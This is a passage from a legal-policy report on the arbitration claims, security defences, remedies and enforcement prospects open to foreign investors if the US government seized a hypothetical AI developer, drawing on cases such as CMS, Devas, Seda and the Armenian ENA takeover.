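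CMS, an American company, owned about 29% of a gas pipeline business. In 2005 its tribunal found that the crisis had been severe but short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. The tribunal awarded CMS $133 million. A year later, in *LG&E v. Argentina*, another tribunal considered the same crisis under the same treaty and excused Argentina from liability for losses between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003. Francisco Rezek, a former ICJ judge, sat on both tribunals. The tribunal in *Sempra* (2007) agreed with the one in *CMS*.

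Part of the disagreement was about which test to apply. The *CMS* and *Sempra* tribunals read the strict conditions of the necessity plea into the treaty's more generous security exception. Annulment committees, which can set aside ICSID awards for a few serious faults, criticised both tribunals for this. In 2007 the *CMS* committee explained that if a security exception applies, the state has not broken the treaty, whereas the necessity plea excuses a breach already found. But the committee had no power to correct an ordinary error of law, so it left the $133 million in damages in place. In 2010 a different committee treated much the same error in *Sempra* as a failure to apply the treaty and annulled the award.

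The tribunal in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008) borrowed a test from trade law to decide whether Argentina's measures were "necessary". The measures had to make a real contribution to ending the crisis, and they failed the test if a reasonably available alternative would have worked as well with less harm to investors. Nearly all of them passed. Argentina had to pay the American insurer only $2.8 million, over government debt that it restructured in late 2004, after the worst of the crisis was over.

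A tribunal that followed *Continental* in a dispute over an AI developer under Jaan Tallinn's treaty would ask whether inspectors or restrictions on the model would have been enough. The dates in *LG&E* suggest that the defence may also last only as long as the danger. If a government made a dangerous model safe within six months but kept control of the company for three years, it might have a defence only for those six months.

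The ICJ, where Japan could enforce its own treaty, has also reviewed "necessary" clauses. According to Bahmaei and Sabzevari, the United States has argued in four ICJ cases that such a clause prevented the court from hearing the dispute, and lost the argument every time. In one of them, *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States said it had destroyed Iranian oil platforms to protect shipping in the Persian Gulf. The court accepted that safe shipping was a security interest but not that the attacks had been necessary. It noted a lack of evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. A government that seized Lab A without first raising the danger with the company would have a similar weakness in its case.

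### Two rulings on one satellite contract

In 2005 the Indian company Devas agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to use the satellites' radio spectrum for broadband and media services. In February 2011 a cabinet committee decided to cancel the contract and reserve the spectrum for national needs, which included defence and paramilitary forces but also railways, public utilities and "societal needs".

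Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued India under one treaty, and Deutsche Telekom, which had paid nearly $100 million for about a fifth of Devas, sued under another. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal in the Mauritian case largely accepted India's security defence, but in 2017 the tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case rejected it.

India's treaty with Mauritius protects any action "directed to" essential security, so India mainly had to show what the cancellation was for. Its treaty with Germany allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary", so India also had to show that the cancellation was necessary. Deutsche Telekom's tribunal said it would give the government some deference and would not require the cancellation to be the only possible solution. But officials had combined military needs with civilian ones, and India had not shown that the military needs required it to cancel the whole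 contract.

The tribunals also saw their role differently. The tribunal in the Mauritian investors' case wrote that national security concerned the "existential core of a State", and that an investor challenging a national security decision had a heavy burden of proving, for example, bad faith. The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case thought that unlimited deference would make the treaty's promises worthless.

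The 60% that White & Case attribute to security is a share of the spectrum. The majority in the Mauritian investors' case decided that India could reasonably reserve up to that much for military purposes, and that taking the other 40% was an expropriation for which India had to pay. The investors later won about $111 million and Deutsche Telekom won about $93 million, though India has resisted paying.

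*Devas* is a weaker precedent for dividing Lab A's losses than it first appears. A government can reserve 60% of the spectrum for the army and leave 40% with a company, but the power to appoint a majority of the board can't be divided that way. To award Lab A's investors 40% of their loss, a tribunal would have to decide how much of the government's motive was national security, which is harder than dividing spectrum. It might well prefer to award the full loss or nothing.

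### Good faith under self-judging clauses

International courts have required good faith even where a treaty leaves a decision to the state. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), France had refused to hand over a criminal file because it considered this harmful to its essential interests. The ICJ accepted that France had very wide discretion but required France to use it in good faith.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel turned this idea into a test in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia answered that the panel had no power to review its security measures. The panel disagreed and asked three things:

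- Whether there was an emergency in international relations, which the panel decided for itself.
- Whether Russia had identified its essential security interests in good faith. States have wide discretion here, but they cannot relabel any concern as security.
- Whether the measures were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that it was implausible that Russia had adopted them to protect those interests.

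Russia won, although it had said little about its security interests. The panel did not need much explanation because the emergency was so close to armed conflict, but it added that a state would have to be more specific about an emergency further removed from war. A bad test result at an AI developer would be much further removed from war than Russia's emergency was.

Saudi Arabia failed part of this test in 2020. It had cut all relations with Qatar, made it hard for beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, to hire Saudi lawyers, and failed to prosecute a pirate service that was showing beIN's programmes. The panel thought that keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers was plausibly connected to ending contact with Qatar, but that failing to prosecute the pirates was not. So a good-faith review can sometimes identify a measure that doesn't serve the stated purpose, even when the emergency is real.

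In December 2022, World Trade Organization (WTO) panels ruled against the United States in several cases in which it had cited national security. The cases concerned its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and its later requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panels found that neither world overcapacity in metals nor the situation in Hong Kong amounted to an emergency in international relations. The US government replied that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions and that it would keep the tariffs. It appealed to a WTO appeals body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, so the rulings never took effect.

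The panels relied on the trade rules' list of permitted situations, which the Singapore agreement lacks, so these defeats help Lab A's Singaporean fund less than they seem to. The fund could use only the last two questions from the Russian case, and a genuine finding that the model helps people make biological weapons would satisfy both.

### The footnote in *Seda v. Colombia*

The Korean footnote seems to leave Lab A's Korean chipmaker without a claim, but the ICSID tribunal in *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024) read an almost identical footnote differently.

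Seda, an American developer, was planning a luxury hotel and apartments near Medellín with several partners. A convicted drug trafficker had owned the land until 2004. The investors had studied the title and checked with prosecutors before buying, but in 2016 the attorney general's office seized the property under a law against laundering criminal proceeds. The investors claimed more than $255 million. Colombia first defended the seizure as a public welfare measure. It invoked the security exception only in February 2022, three years into the arbitration.

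Colombia argued that the footnote ended the case. The United States intervened to support Colombia, against American investors, and said that only the two governments could judge whether either had invoked the exception in good faith. When asked what an investor could do about an arbitrary invocation, the US representative said the investor could turn to its home government.

The tribunal held that governments must be explicit if they want to exclude all review. The footnote did not use the word "non-justiciable", unlike the letters between India and Singapore and a declaration that Colombia signed with India in 2009. The footnote also required the tribunal to make a finding, so the exception could not apply automatically. The tribunal concluded that it could review Colombia's good faith.

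The obvious objection is that the footnote prescribes what the tribunal must find, and it is hard to see what it adds if arbitrators apply the same review they would have applied without it. The tribunal answered that the words "for greater certainty" meant that the footnote only explained the clause. Bahmaei and Sabzevari, who had argued for good-faith review of the Korean footnote two years earlier, add that a treaty obligation means little if a state can escape it at will. That is a good reason not to write such a footnote, but it is weaker support for an interpretation of this one. The US reading still seems closer to the text, though the tribunal rejected it.

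Colombia won anyway. The tribunal accepted that fighting drug traffickers was an essential security interest and that seizing land with a criminal history could plausibly serve it. It called its own review "light-touch", and several of its rulings would help a government that seized an AI developer:

- Colombia could invoke security years after the seizure. The tribunal did not treat the change of reason as a sign of bad faith, because new facts had emerged as the criminal investigation developed.
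- The investors complained that Colombia had taken their property while leaving the alleged criminals' other assets alone. The tribunal said that it could not tell Colombia how to run its investigations.
- Whether another measure would have been more plausibly connected to the security interest was "not a relevant consideration".

The last ruling is the most damaging for Lab A's investors. Their best argument under a "necessary" clause would be to question why the danger required a takeover when inspectors might have been enough, but that argument would count for little under *Seda*.

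The tribunal did leave investors one possible argument. Colombian law exempted people who had bought property in good faith. The tribunal said that if everyone had agreed that Seda was such a buyer, Colombia might have had to explain why the exemption didn't apply. By the same reasoning, a tribunal might ask for an explanation if US law required officials to consider milder measures before taking control of a developer and they plainly hadn't done so.

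*Seda* may not remain good authority, because ICSID's notice in *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* scheduled a hearing on annulment for 4 and 5 May 2026. South Korea could also weaken the precedent for its own companies if it used the footnote to resist any review of the Coupang claim, because the US government could then quote that argument against a Korean shareholder in an AI developer.

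### Deference without an exception

Tribunals can also defer to a government on security when deciding whether it broke a treaty promise at all. Global Telecom, an Egyptian group, held about two-thirds of the equity in a Canadian mobile operator but only about a third of the votes, and it wanted to convert its non-voting shares into voting ones. Canada reviewed the plan on security grounds and would not allow it. According to White & Case, the tribunal in *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) showed significant deference to Canada's decision.

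The US government would welcome this precedent, because the dispute was about who should hold the votes in a sensitive company. But Canada only kept a foreign investor from gaining control rather than taking control itself, and nobody seems to have suggested that it wanted to punish the company's leaders.

*Huawei v. Sweden* could become the leading case on a technology ban under a treaty that seems to have no security exception. In 2020, Sweden barred Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks and ordered operators to remove what they had already installed. Huawei sued under the treaty between China and Sweden. The tribunal refused to consider Sweden's preliminary objections separately because they were intertwined with the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden* (2024)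 records that the tribunal held its main hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024. White & Case still described the case as under way in 2026.

A state whose treaty has no security exception can still plead necessity. Tribunals take the conditions for this plea from Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which most lawyers treat as a statement of customary law. The state's act must be the only way to avert the peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other countries concerned. The state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it broke excludes the plea, or if the state contributed to the emergency.

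The plea of necessity rarely succeeds. Argentina relied on it under treaties that had no security exception, and mostly lost. In *National Grid v. Argentina* (2008), for example, the tribunal rejected the plea because Argentina had contributed to its own crisis. The tribunal in *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016) accepted it. Investors in a seized AI developer might similarly argue that the government had contributed to the danger by refusing for years to regulate the industry.

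### Whether the state still has to pay

A state that proves its security defence may still owe compensation, depending on which defence it used. The International Law Commission deliberately left open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must pay for material losses. The *CMS* tribunal thought that Argentina would have had to pay even if its necessity plea had succeeded, but the *LG&E* tribunal held that investors had to bear their losses during the emergency.

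A treaty exception is better for the state because, on the *CMS* committee's reasoning, a measure that falls within the exception does not breach the treaty, so the state owes no compensation. The investors in *Seda* argued that the exception let Colombia keep the land but still required it to pay for it. The tribunal replied that this reading would leave the exception with almost no effect, because arbitrators normally order compensation rather than the return of seized property.

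Where a clause says only "necessary", investors whose shares a government had taken outright could make a better argument. Even if security required taking the shares, it would seldom require taking them without compensation. Argentina could argue that it had run out of money and that keeping its promises to investors would have deepened the crisis, but the United States could hardly argue that paying a few billion dollars would endanger its security. This argument would not help Lab A's foreign shareholders much, because the government has not taken their shares.

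### A real danger and an invented one

Suppose that in one version of the Lab A seizure, government scientists test the newest model and find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. In another, they find that it can't, but a political appointee rewrites their summary to say that it can. The public announcement, the official reason and the seizure are the same in both.

| Standard | Genuine finding | Fabricated finding |
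|---|---|---|
| Necessity plea | Defence probably fails | Defence fails |
| "Necessary" clause | Depends on whether milder measures would have worked | Defence fails |
| "Directed to" clause, as in *Devas* | Defence probably succeeds | Defence fails if the investors prove bad faith |
| Good-faith review, as in *Seda* | Defence succeeds | Defence fails if the investors prove bad faith |
| Non-reviewable exception, as the United States reads it | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |

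A plea of necessity would probably fail even if the danger was real, because a takeover is unlikely to be the only way to handle it. The investors would still have to prove that the government broke the treaty. If the danger was real and officials acted on it honestly, a claim of unfair treatment could easily fail under the narrow American standard. The investors would have a much stronger case if the finding of danger was fabricated.

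A treaty clause that allows only "necessary" security measures works better against a fabricated finding of danger than good-faith review does, because the government has to prove that the danger existed and may fail if it keeps its test results secret. But a government that has good reason to keep its results secret could also lose.

Arbitrators reviewing for good faith can tell the two versions apart only if they look beyond plausibility, because a false report about biological weapons is as plausibly connected to national security as a true one. They would have to ask whether officials believed the report. The *Seda* tribunal upheld Colombia's defence because it saw no sign of bad faith in the record. Since the government can withhold the tests, the investors would probably need testimony from one of the scientists or a leaked copy of the original summary to show bad faith.

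On the US reading of the Korean footnote, even the leaked summary would not help the Korean chipmaker. If tribunals follow *Seda*, the chipmaker again has an arguable claim for its $10 billion holding, and the total stake with arguable claims rises from 2% of Lab A to 3%, or $30 billion. If the Singaporean fund and the chipmaker proved that the finding was fabricated, they could together seek up to $3 billion for a 10% fall in the share price. If the finding was genuine, they would probably get nothing.

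## How long a claim takes, what a tribunal can order and what gets paid

A government could take control of Lab A's newest model in a day, but a shareholder's claim would usually take three to five years to produce a money award, which the shareholder would then have to collect.

### From notice to award

The procedure in the US–Korea agreement is typical of recent American treaties. Under *Chapter Eleven Investment*, a shareholder must give the government 90 days' written notice before filing a claim and wait until six months after the events in dispute. The two periods can overlap, so a shareholder that sends its notice promptly can file about six months after a seizure. The government has to publish the notice, so the accusation becomes public early.

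The shareholder also chooses the arbitration rules. No national court can review an award made under the ICSID convention, but under the UNCITRAL rules, the courts at the legal place of arbitration can set an award aside on limited grounds. The tribunal picks that place if the two sides can't agree. Investment cases outside the ICSID convention are regularly based in the United States, according to *Investment Treaty Arbitration* by the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman (2025). In a case based there, American judges would decide whether an award against their own government stood. GIC would have to weigh this risk against the advantage of the UNCITRAL rules, under which it wouldn't have to argue about whether it is an arm of the Singaporean state.

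Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides try to agree on a third to preside. If the tribunal is still incomplete after 75 days, either side can ask ICSID's secretary-general to fill the empty places, so the government can't block a case by refusing to take part.

The government can ask for an early dismissal. If it does so within 45 days, the tribunal must suspend work on the merits and rule within 150 days, or 210 at most. When the government argues that a claim would fail as a matter of law, the tribunal must assume that the shareholder's factual allegations are true. The US reading of the security footnote in the Korean agreement is well suited to this kind of objection. If the tribunal accepted that reading, the Korean chipmaker could lose its case about seventeen months after the seizure, before the government had produced any documents about the model.

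A case that survives goes on to written arguments, document requests and witnesses. Either side can then ask to comment on a draft of the ruling on liability, which can add three and a half months. A winning investor must wait at least 90 more days under the UNCITRAL rules, or 120 under the ICSID convention, before trying to collect. If the government challenges the award, the investor must wait until the challenge is over, which often takes about two years for an ICSID annulment.

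*Seda* took about five years to reach an award, and the main Yukos case took about nine.

A defending state spends about $5.7 million per case on lawyers and arbitrators, according to UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025). Investors usually spend a similar amount, which a fund that has lost $2 billion can easily afford but most individual shareholders cannot. States have won about 38% of concluded treaty cases and investors about 29%, and most of the others were settled or stopped without a decision. Investors seem to do better once they get past the early objections. In a smaller group of cases brought under national investment laws, tribunals found the state liable in 58% of decisions on the merits.

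As of 2025, the United States had never lost a publicly known investor-state case, according to Pillsbury. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)* reports that the country had also lost none as of 2012, when the State Department listed 17 claims against it, all but one from Canadian investors.

The earlier claims are a limited guide for Lab A's investors, because most were about ordinary regulation, trade measures or court proceedings, and none was about the seizure of a major company. But an investor can lose to the United States even when the tribunal agrees it was treated badly. In *Loewen v. United States* (2003), a Canadian funeral company complained about a Mississippi trial that had ended in a $500 million verdict against it. The tribunal called the trial a disgrace but dismissed the claim, partly because the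 company had reorganised as an American business while the case was under way.

### Orders that come before the award

Model weights are computer files, so officials with the right passwords could copy them in hours. A new board could give the staff instructions on its first day. AI developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and those contracts would stay with the developer after a takeover of its board. Employees could resign, but that would reduce the developer's value without giving control back to anyone. A shareholder could not file a claim until six months later, and by then the government might already have passed the model to other agencies or trained a new one.

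Many tribunals can make interim orders to protect both sides' rights until the final decision. Under the Korean agreement, a tribunal can order the government to preserve evidence, but it can't "enjoin the application of a measure" that the investor is challenging, so it couldn't suspend the seizure. An order to preserve evidence could still be useful if it kept officials from destroying the original version of a safety test. Once his tribunal existed, Jaan Tallinn might be able to ask for more, because American treaties from the 1990s generally lack this restriction.

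Some arbitration bodies appoint an emergency arbitrator to act before there is a tribunal. The arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC) tries to appoint one within 24 hours, and the arbitrator normally decides within five days of receiving the case. Lowther and Hummelmose (2026), in *SCC Practice Note*, report 67 applications from 2010 to the end of 2025. Applicants typically have to show that they have a reasonable chance of winning, that the request is urgent and that money could not repair the harm, and the order has to be proportionate.

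One of these cases was a contract dispute between a Danish company and its former Russian subsidiary. Russia had put the subsidiary under "temporary management", and the subsidiary kept using the Danish company's trademarks. The emergency arbitrator thought the Danish company had probably lost control of the subsidiary, accepted that money might not repair the damage to its brands, and ordered the subsidiary to stop using the trademarks. Lab A's investors could make a similar argument about model weights, since compensation can't undo copying.

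But they probably couldn't get an emergency arbitrator. Neither ICSID nor UNCITRAL provides for one, and under the Korean agreement an investor can use another institution, such as the SCC, only if the US government agrees.

### Electric Networks of Armenia

The recent takeover of Electric Networks of Armenia (ENA), which distributes the country's electricity, tested how much an emergency order can do. The Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan and his family own ENA, at least partly through a Cypriot company, Liormand Holdings.

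In June 2025 Karapetyan publicly defended the Armenian Apostolic Church, whose clergy Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan had criticised. The authorities arrested him on 18 June for allegedly calling for a seizure of power. At about the same time, the government announced that it would nationalise ENA, according to Orda.kz's *Armenian Media Claim Stockholm Chamber of Commerce Blocks Armenia’s Nationalization*. Parliament passed the necessary legislation in July.

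The owners began arbitration at the SCC under a 1995 treaty between Armenia and Cyprus. UNCTAD's *Karapetyan and others v. Armenia* (2025) lists indirect expropriation and unfair treatment among their claims. According to ARKA's *Arbitration Tribunal of Stockholm Chamber of Commerce upholds binding nature* (2026), they applied for emergency relief on 16 July, and six days later the emergency arbitrator told Armenia not to apply the new laws to ENA or take further steps towards expropriating it. The arbitrator refused the owners' request to stop prosecutions and raids.

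Armenia kept its own temporary administrator in charge of ENA. It argued that his task, preventing a deliberately caused energy crisis and risks to state security, was separate from the dispute before the arbitrator, according to Armenpress' *Government reacts to ENA arbitration ruling*. It added that the law sets procedures for recognising foreign awards. On 29 July the owners asked the arbitrator to restore the situation as it stood on 16 July. The arbitrator refused because the request went beyond their first application, according to the prime minister's office, as relayed in PAN.am's *Emergency arbitrator rejects new ENA shareholder claims* (2025). In November the regulator revoked ENA's licence, citing violations that threatened energy security, according to Kommersant's *Стокгольмский трибунал отклонил требования Карапетяна по «Электросетям Армении»*.

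By December the owners had a full tribunal. They asked it to restore the licence and the old managers, remove the administrator and forbid a forced sale. It refused on 24 December and made them pay the costs of the request, according to the Government of Armenia's *Stockholm Arbitration Tribunal completely rejects all claims in Karapetyans’ mediation* (2026). The owners say the decision also confirmed that the July order was binding and left Armenia's alleged violations for later. Both accounts could be accurate if the tribunal upheld the order without reversing anything Armenia had done despite it.

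The government had at one point offered about $62.3 million for the shares on condition that the owners return ten years of dividends, which would have reduced the net price to roughly $380,000, according to Interfax's *Правительство Армении одобрило будущую национализацию "Электросетей" Карапетяна*. The family rejected the offer. Karapetyan had meanwhile founded a political party, which came second in the June 2026 election with 23.3% of the vote.

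Later that month the tribunal agreed to rule first on Armenia's jurisdictional objections. One objection is that the Karapetyans are not "investors" under the treaty, according to Armenpress' *SCC Arbitration Institute grants key request by the Armenian government*. If that objection succeeded, the Cypriot company might be the only claimant left, and OBOZ.UA's *Вірменія націоналізує енергокомпанію російського олігарха Карапетяна* puts its stake at only about 30%.

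On 15 October 2026 the government declared an overriding public interest in all of ENA's shares and set 1 October 2027 as the deadline for completing the transfer. Tashir Capital, part of Karapetyan's business group, called this another violation of the emergency order, according to PAN.am's *Tashir Capital says government decision on ENA violates arbitration ruling*. In early November investigators detained Karapetyan again, over alleged embezzlement and money laundering at ENA, as Vedomosti's *Главу оппозиционной «Сильной Армении» Карапетяна арестовали на месяц* (2026) reports. A court moved him to house arrest on 3 December. He denies the accusations and considers the case political, according to Report's *Суд в Армении перевел Самвела Карапетяна под домашний арест* (2026).

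Armenia still doesn't own the shares. The emergency order may be part of the reason, though domestic procedure might explain the delay equally well. The order did not keep the owners in control of ENA, which the state has been running for about seventeen months. The tribunal has yet to decide whether it can hear the case. ENA's owners had advantages that Lab A's foreign shareholders would lack, including a majority stake and a treaty under which an emergency arbitrator could act within days.

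### Money instead of control

A tribunal under the Korean agreement can't force the government to give up control of seized property, because it must let the government pay compensation instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that the tribunal also can't order the government to withdraw a measure the tribunal has found unlawful.

Such limits exist mainly because governments don't want foreign arbitrators to decide which policies they may keep. An order to return a company would also be hard to enforce abroad, because the ICSID convention only requires other countries' courts to enforce an award's monetary obligations.

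In a control-share seizure, the tribunal would have nothing to return to the Singaporean fund anyway, since the fund still has all its shares. The tribunal can't award punitive damages either. The fund could therefore win its case by proving that officials invented an emergency, but that proof wouldn't increase its compensation, which is based on its loss.

### What the shares are worth

If the government takes a foreign investor's shares in a listed company, the share price is the obvious evidence of their fair market value. That price already reflects the lack of control in a small holding, so the government shouldn't get a further discount because the investor is a minority shareholder.

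A private company is harder to value. An expert might value the whole business, and the government would argue that a 2% stake is worth less than 2% of that figure because its owner can't choose the directors or easily find a buyer. A 25% discount would reduce the Singaporean fund's $20 billion to $15 billion.

The rule that protects investors from a fall in price caused by news of the taking doesn't clearly cover a fall caused by earlier government pressure. Suppose the government forbids its agencies to buy from Lab A, and the shares fall by 20%, cutting the value of the fund's stake from $20 billion to $16 billion. Six months later the government seizes the company, and the stake is still worth $16 billion just before the seizure. To recover the lost $4 billion, the fund would have to show that the ban was an early step in the expropriation or broke the treaty by itself.

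ENA's owners have a similar problem. Armenia has promised them market value, but the valuation will follow a long period of state management and the loss of the licence. According to OBOZ.UA, it will also take into account possible liabilities and legal claims. The tribunal could choose an earlier valuation date if it found that the expropriation began when the administrator took over.

Investors sometimes benefit from a later valuation date. The tribunals in *ADC* and the main Yukos case valued the investors' losses as of the date of the award, because the expropriations were unlawful and the assets had since risen in value. The choice of date could matter a great deal for an AI developer. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose roughly eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026. The government would argue that nobody can know how the company would have grown without the seizure.

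Investors who keep their shares can claim only the difference between the actual share price and what it would have been if the government had treated them fairly. If the shares recovered before the hearing, perhaps because Lab A had won large government contracts, the investors might have little loss left to prove.

### Collecting the money

ICSID's convention requires every member country to enforce an award of money like a final judgment of its own courts. The New York Convention of 1958 covers awards made under other rules and lets courts refuse enforcement on a few grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy. The United States applies the New York Convention only to commercial disputes, so the Korean agreement provides that investors' claims count as commercial.

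Neither convention removes a state's immunity from execution, which protects most government property from seizure. Creditors usually cannot seize embassies, military equipment or central-bank reserves, and mostly have to look for property that the state uses for business.

The Yukos shareholders have been trying to collect from Russia since 2014. A Dutch court set their awards aside in 2016 because Russia had signed but never ratified the treaty the shareholders relied on. An appeals court reinstated the awards in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then interest had raised the total to more than $65 billion, and the shareholders seem to have collected very little of it. In 2015 they froze Russian state assets in Belgium and France, and both countries then passed laws that made such freezes harder. In August 2025 an American appeals court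 sent their enforcement case back to a lower court to reconsider whether Russia had agreed to arbitrate.

The dispute over Devas's satellite contract produced two treaty awards and a 2015 award from another tribunal, which ordered the Indian state company Antrix to pay Devas $562.5 million for breaking the contract. An American appeals court refused to enforce the 2015 award because Antrix had too few connections with the United States. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *CC/Devas (Mauritius) v. Antrix*. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act requires no such connection if an exception to immunity applies and the creditor has properly served the papers. It left open whether the Constitution requires a connection.

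This ruling makes it easier to bring foreign states and their companies before American courts, but the creditor still has to find property it can take. In 2022, Devas's investors got a French court order over a government-owned apartment in Paris worth a tiny part of what they were owed. The ruling could help Aramco's venture fund if it ever won an award against China over Zhipu, since the fund could look for Chinese commercial property in the United States. The ruling wouldn't help Lab A's investors, because the Act protects foreign states, not the American government.

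The United States has promised in the Korean agreement to provide for the enforcement of awards on its territory, and the Treasury could probably pay an award from a standing fund for judgments against the government. But if it did not pay, no court would let the creditor seize federal property in the United States, and most of the government's property abroad, such as embassies and bases, is immune.

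The seizure itself might give investors more property from which to collect an award. In 2018 an American court treated Venezuela's state oil company as an extension of the state, which let the Canadian miner Crystallex pursue the oil company's American business to collect an award of about $1.2 billion. If officials ran Lab A from day to day, its investors could ask foreign courts to treat the company in the same way and let them seize its overseas data centres. The Singaporean fund, one of those investors, would still own 2% of the company whose property it was seizing.

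The investors' best hope is probably voluntary payment. The United States paid Norway about $12 million, under protest, after losing a 1922 arbitration over ships it had requisitioned during the First World War. A government that had seized a company for political reasons might refuse, but its successor might pay to restore the country's reputation with investors.

### What Lab A's seizure might cost

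Suppose the US government took or destroyed the Singaporean fund's entire $20 billion stake without paying for it. If the fund had a 30% chance of winning and a 50% chance of collecting after a win, the expected cost to the government would be $20 billion × 30% × 50% = $3 billion. That is 0.3% of Lab A's $1 trillion value.

If a control-share seizure cut the share price by 40%, the fund would lose $8 billion and the expected cost would be $1.2 billion. The table also includes the 10% fall and two other pairs of probabilities.

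| Loss to the Singaporean fund | 10% chance of winning, 20% of collecting | 30% chance of winning, 50% of collecting | 60% chance of winning, 90% of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stake, $20 billion | $0.4 billion | $3 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 40% fall, $8 billion | $0.16 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 10% fall, $2 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

The 30% chance of winning is close to the average for investors in treaty cases. The lowest chances might fit a case in which the model was partly dangerous and the government refused on principle to pay. The highest would need something like a leaked test report and a later government that wanted to settle.

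These sums are based on a winning investor getting everything it asks for. UNCTAD puts the average award in treaty cases at about 35% of the damages claimed, which would reduce the $3 billion to about $1 billion. The percentage is probably higher for a listed company, because a public share price makes it harder to inflate a claim.

If tribunals also let the Korean chipmaker's claim proceed, as they might under *Seda*, the middle estimates would rise by half, to $4.5 billion for the loss of both stakes and $1.8 billion for a 40% fall. If treaties covered all $150 billion of foreign holdings, the estimate for a complete loss, using the same chances, would be $22.5 billion, or 2.25% of Lab A's value.

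## What the investor's home government can do

The Japanese group and the Gulf fund, which together own $120 billion of Lab A, cannot go to arbitration. If American courts failed them, they could only ask their own governments for help. A home government can sue the United States or put economic and diplomatic pressure on it. Japan could sue, but it probably would not, and a judgment would take years. Pressure can work within weeks, as China found in its dispute with the Netherlands over the chipmaker Nexperia, but few countries that invest in American AI developers could press the United States as hard as China pressed the Netherlands.

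### How states sue each other

When a government takes up an investor's complaint, the claim belongs to the government, which decides whether to sue, what settlement to accept and when to give up. SoftBank would have to persuade Japanese officials to take up its case, and they have many other matters to discuss with the United States. It would also usually have to go through the American courts first, unless they offered no reasonable chance of success.

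A government willing to bring a case still needs a court that can hear it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and FCN treaties often contain that acceptance. The United States signed about twenty of them in the two decades after the Second World War, including with Japan, South Korea, West Germany and the Netherlands. Under most of them, a dispute about the treaty goes to the ICJ if diplomacy fails to settle it.

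Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have no such treaty. Singapore could use its trade agreement's procedure for disputes between governments, which lets a winning government withdraw trade benefits if the other side doesn't comply. But Singapore charges almost no tariffs on American goods, and raising them would mostly hurt its own importers.

### The requisition in Palermo

The ICJ case closest to a seizure of Lab A is *ELSI* (1989). Raytheon, an American defence company, owned ELSI, a loss-making electronics maker in Palermo with about 900 workers. In March 1968 Raytheon decided to close the plant and sell its assets in an orderly way. On 1 April the mayor requisitioned the plant for six months, citing the threat to jobs and public order. ELSI filed for bankruptcy within the month, and a state-owned group later bought the plant.

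In August 1969 the prefect of Palermo annulled the requisition. He found that it could not have achieved its stated purpose, and that the mayor had ordered it partly to show the public that the authorities were doing something. The United States took the case to the ICJ in 1987 and asked for about $12.7 million plus interest.

The court's five-judge chamber rejected the claim by four votes to one. It thought the United States had not proved that the requisition, rather than ELSI's near-insolvency, prevented an orderly sale. It also held that an act can be unlawful under domestic law without being arbitrary under the treaty, and it described an arbitrary act as one that "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety".

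Lab A is not close to insolvency, so Japan would have less trouble proving what caused the loss. The definition of arbitrariness is a bigger problem. The United States lost even though the mayor's stated reason could not justify what he did and an Italian official had said so in writing.

*ELSI* did help shareholders' home governments in one respect. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ had refused to let Belgium sue over Spain's treatment of a Canadian company with mostly Belgian shareholders, because the harm was to the company. In *ELSI*, however, the chamber considered a US claim over harm to an Italian company, because the treaty gave American shareholders rights of their own.

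### Iran's case against the United States

In 2016 Iran sued the United States under a 1955 treaty over American laws that let victims of terrorism collect court judgments from frozen Iranian assets. The largest asset was about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the ICJ held that it could not rule on that money, because a central bank carrying out sovereign functions is not a "company" under the treaty. But it found that the United States had treated Iranian companies unreasonably and taken their property without compensation.

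Much of the court's reasoning would help Japan. The court said a measure is unreasonable if it has no legitimate public purpose, if it isn't suited to that purpose, or if the harm it does is manifestly excessive. The United States relied on a security exception for "necessary" measures. The court allowed it some discretion but would not simply take its word, and found it had not shown that freezing the assets was necessary. The court also excused the Iranian companies from further litigation in American courts, because those courts had to apply the laws Congress had passed.

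The case took nearly seven years. The judges left the amount of compensation to negotiation, and the United States does not seem to have paid anything.

### What the 1953 treaty would give Japan

The United States and Japan promise each other's investors "the most constant protection and security" for their property. Neither country may take that property except for a public purpose and with prompt payment of just compensation. A protocol also requires compensation for interests that investors hold indirectly in the property taken.

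These provisions would help if the government took the Japanese group's shares. They would probably also help if it took Lab A's model weights, since the group has an indirect interest in everything Lab A owns. But they would not help much in a control-share seizure, because the group has no interest in the special shares.

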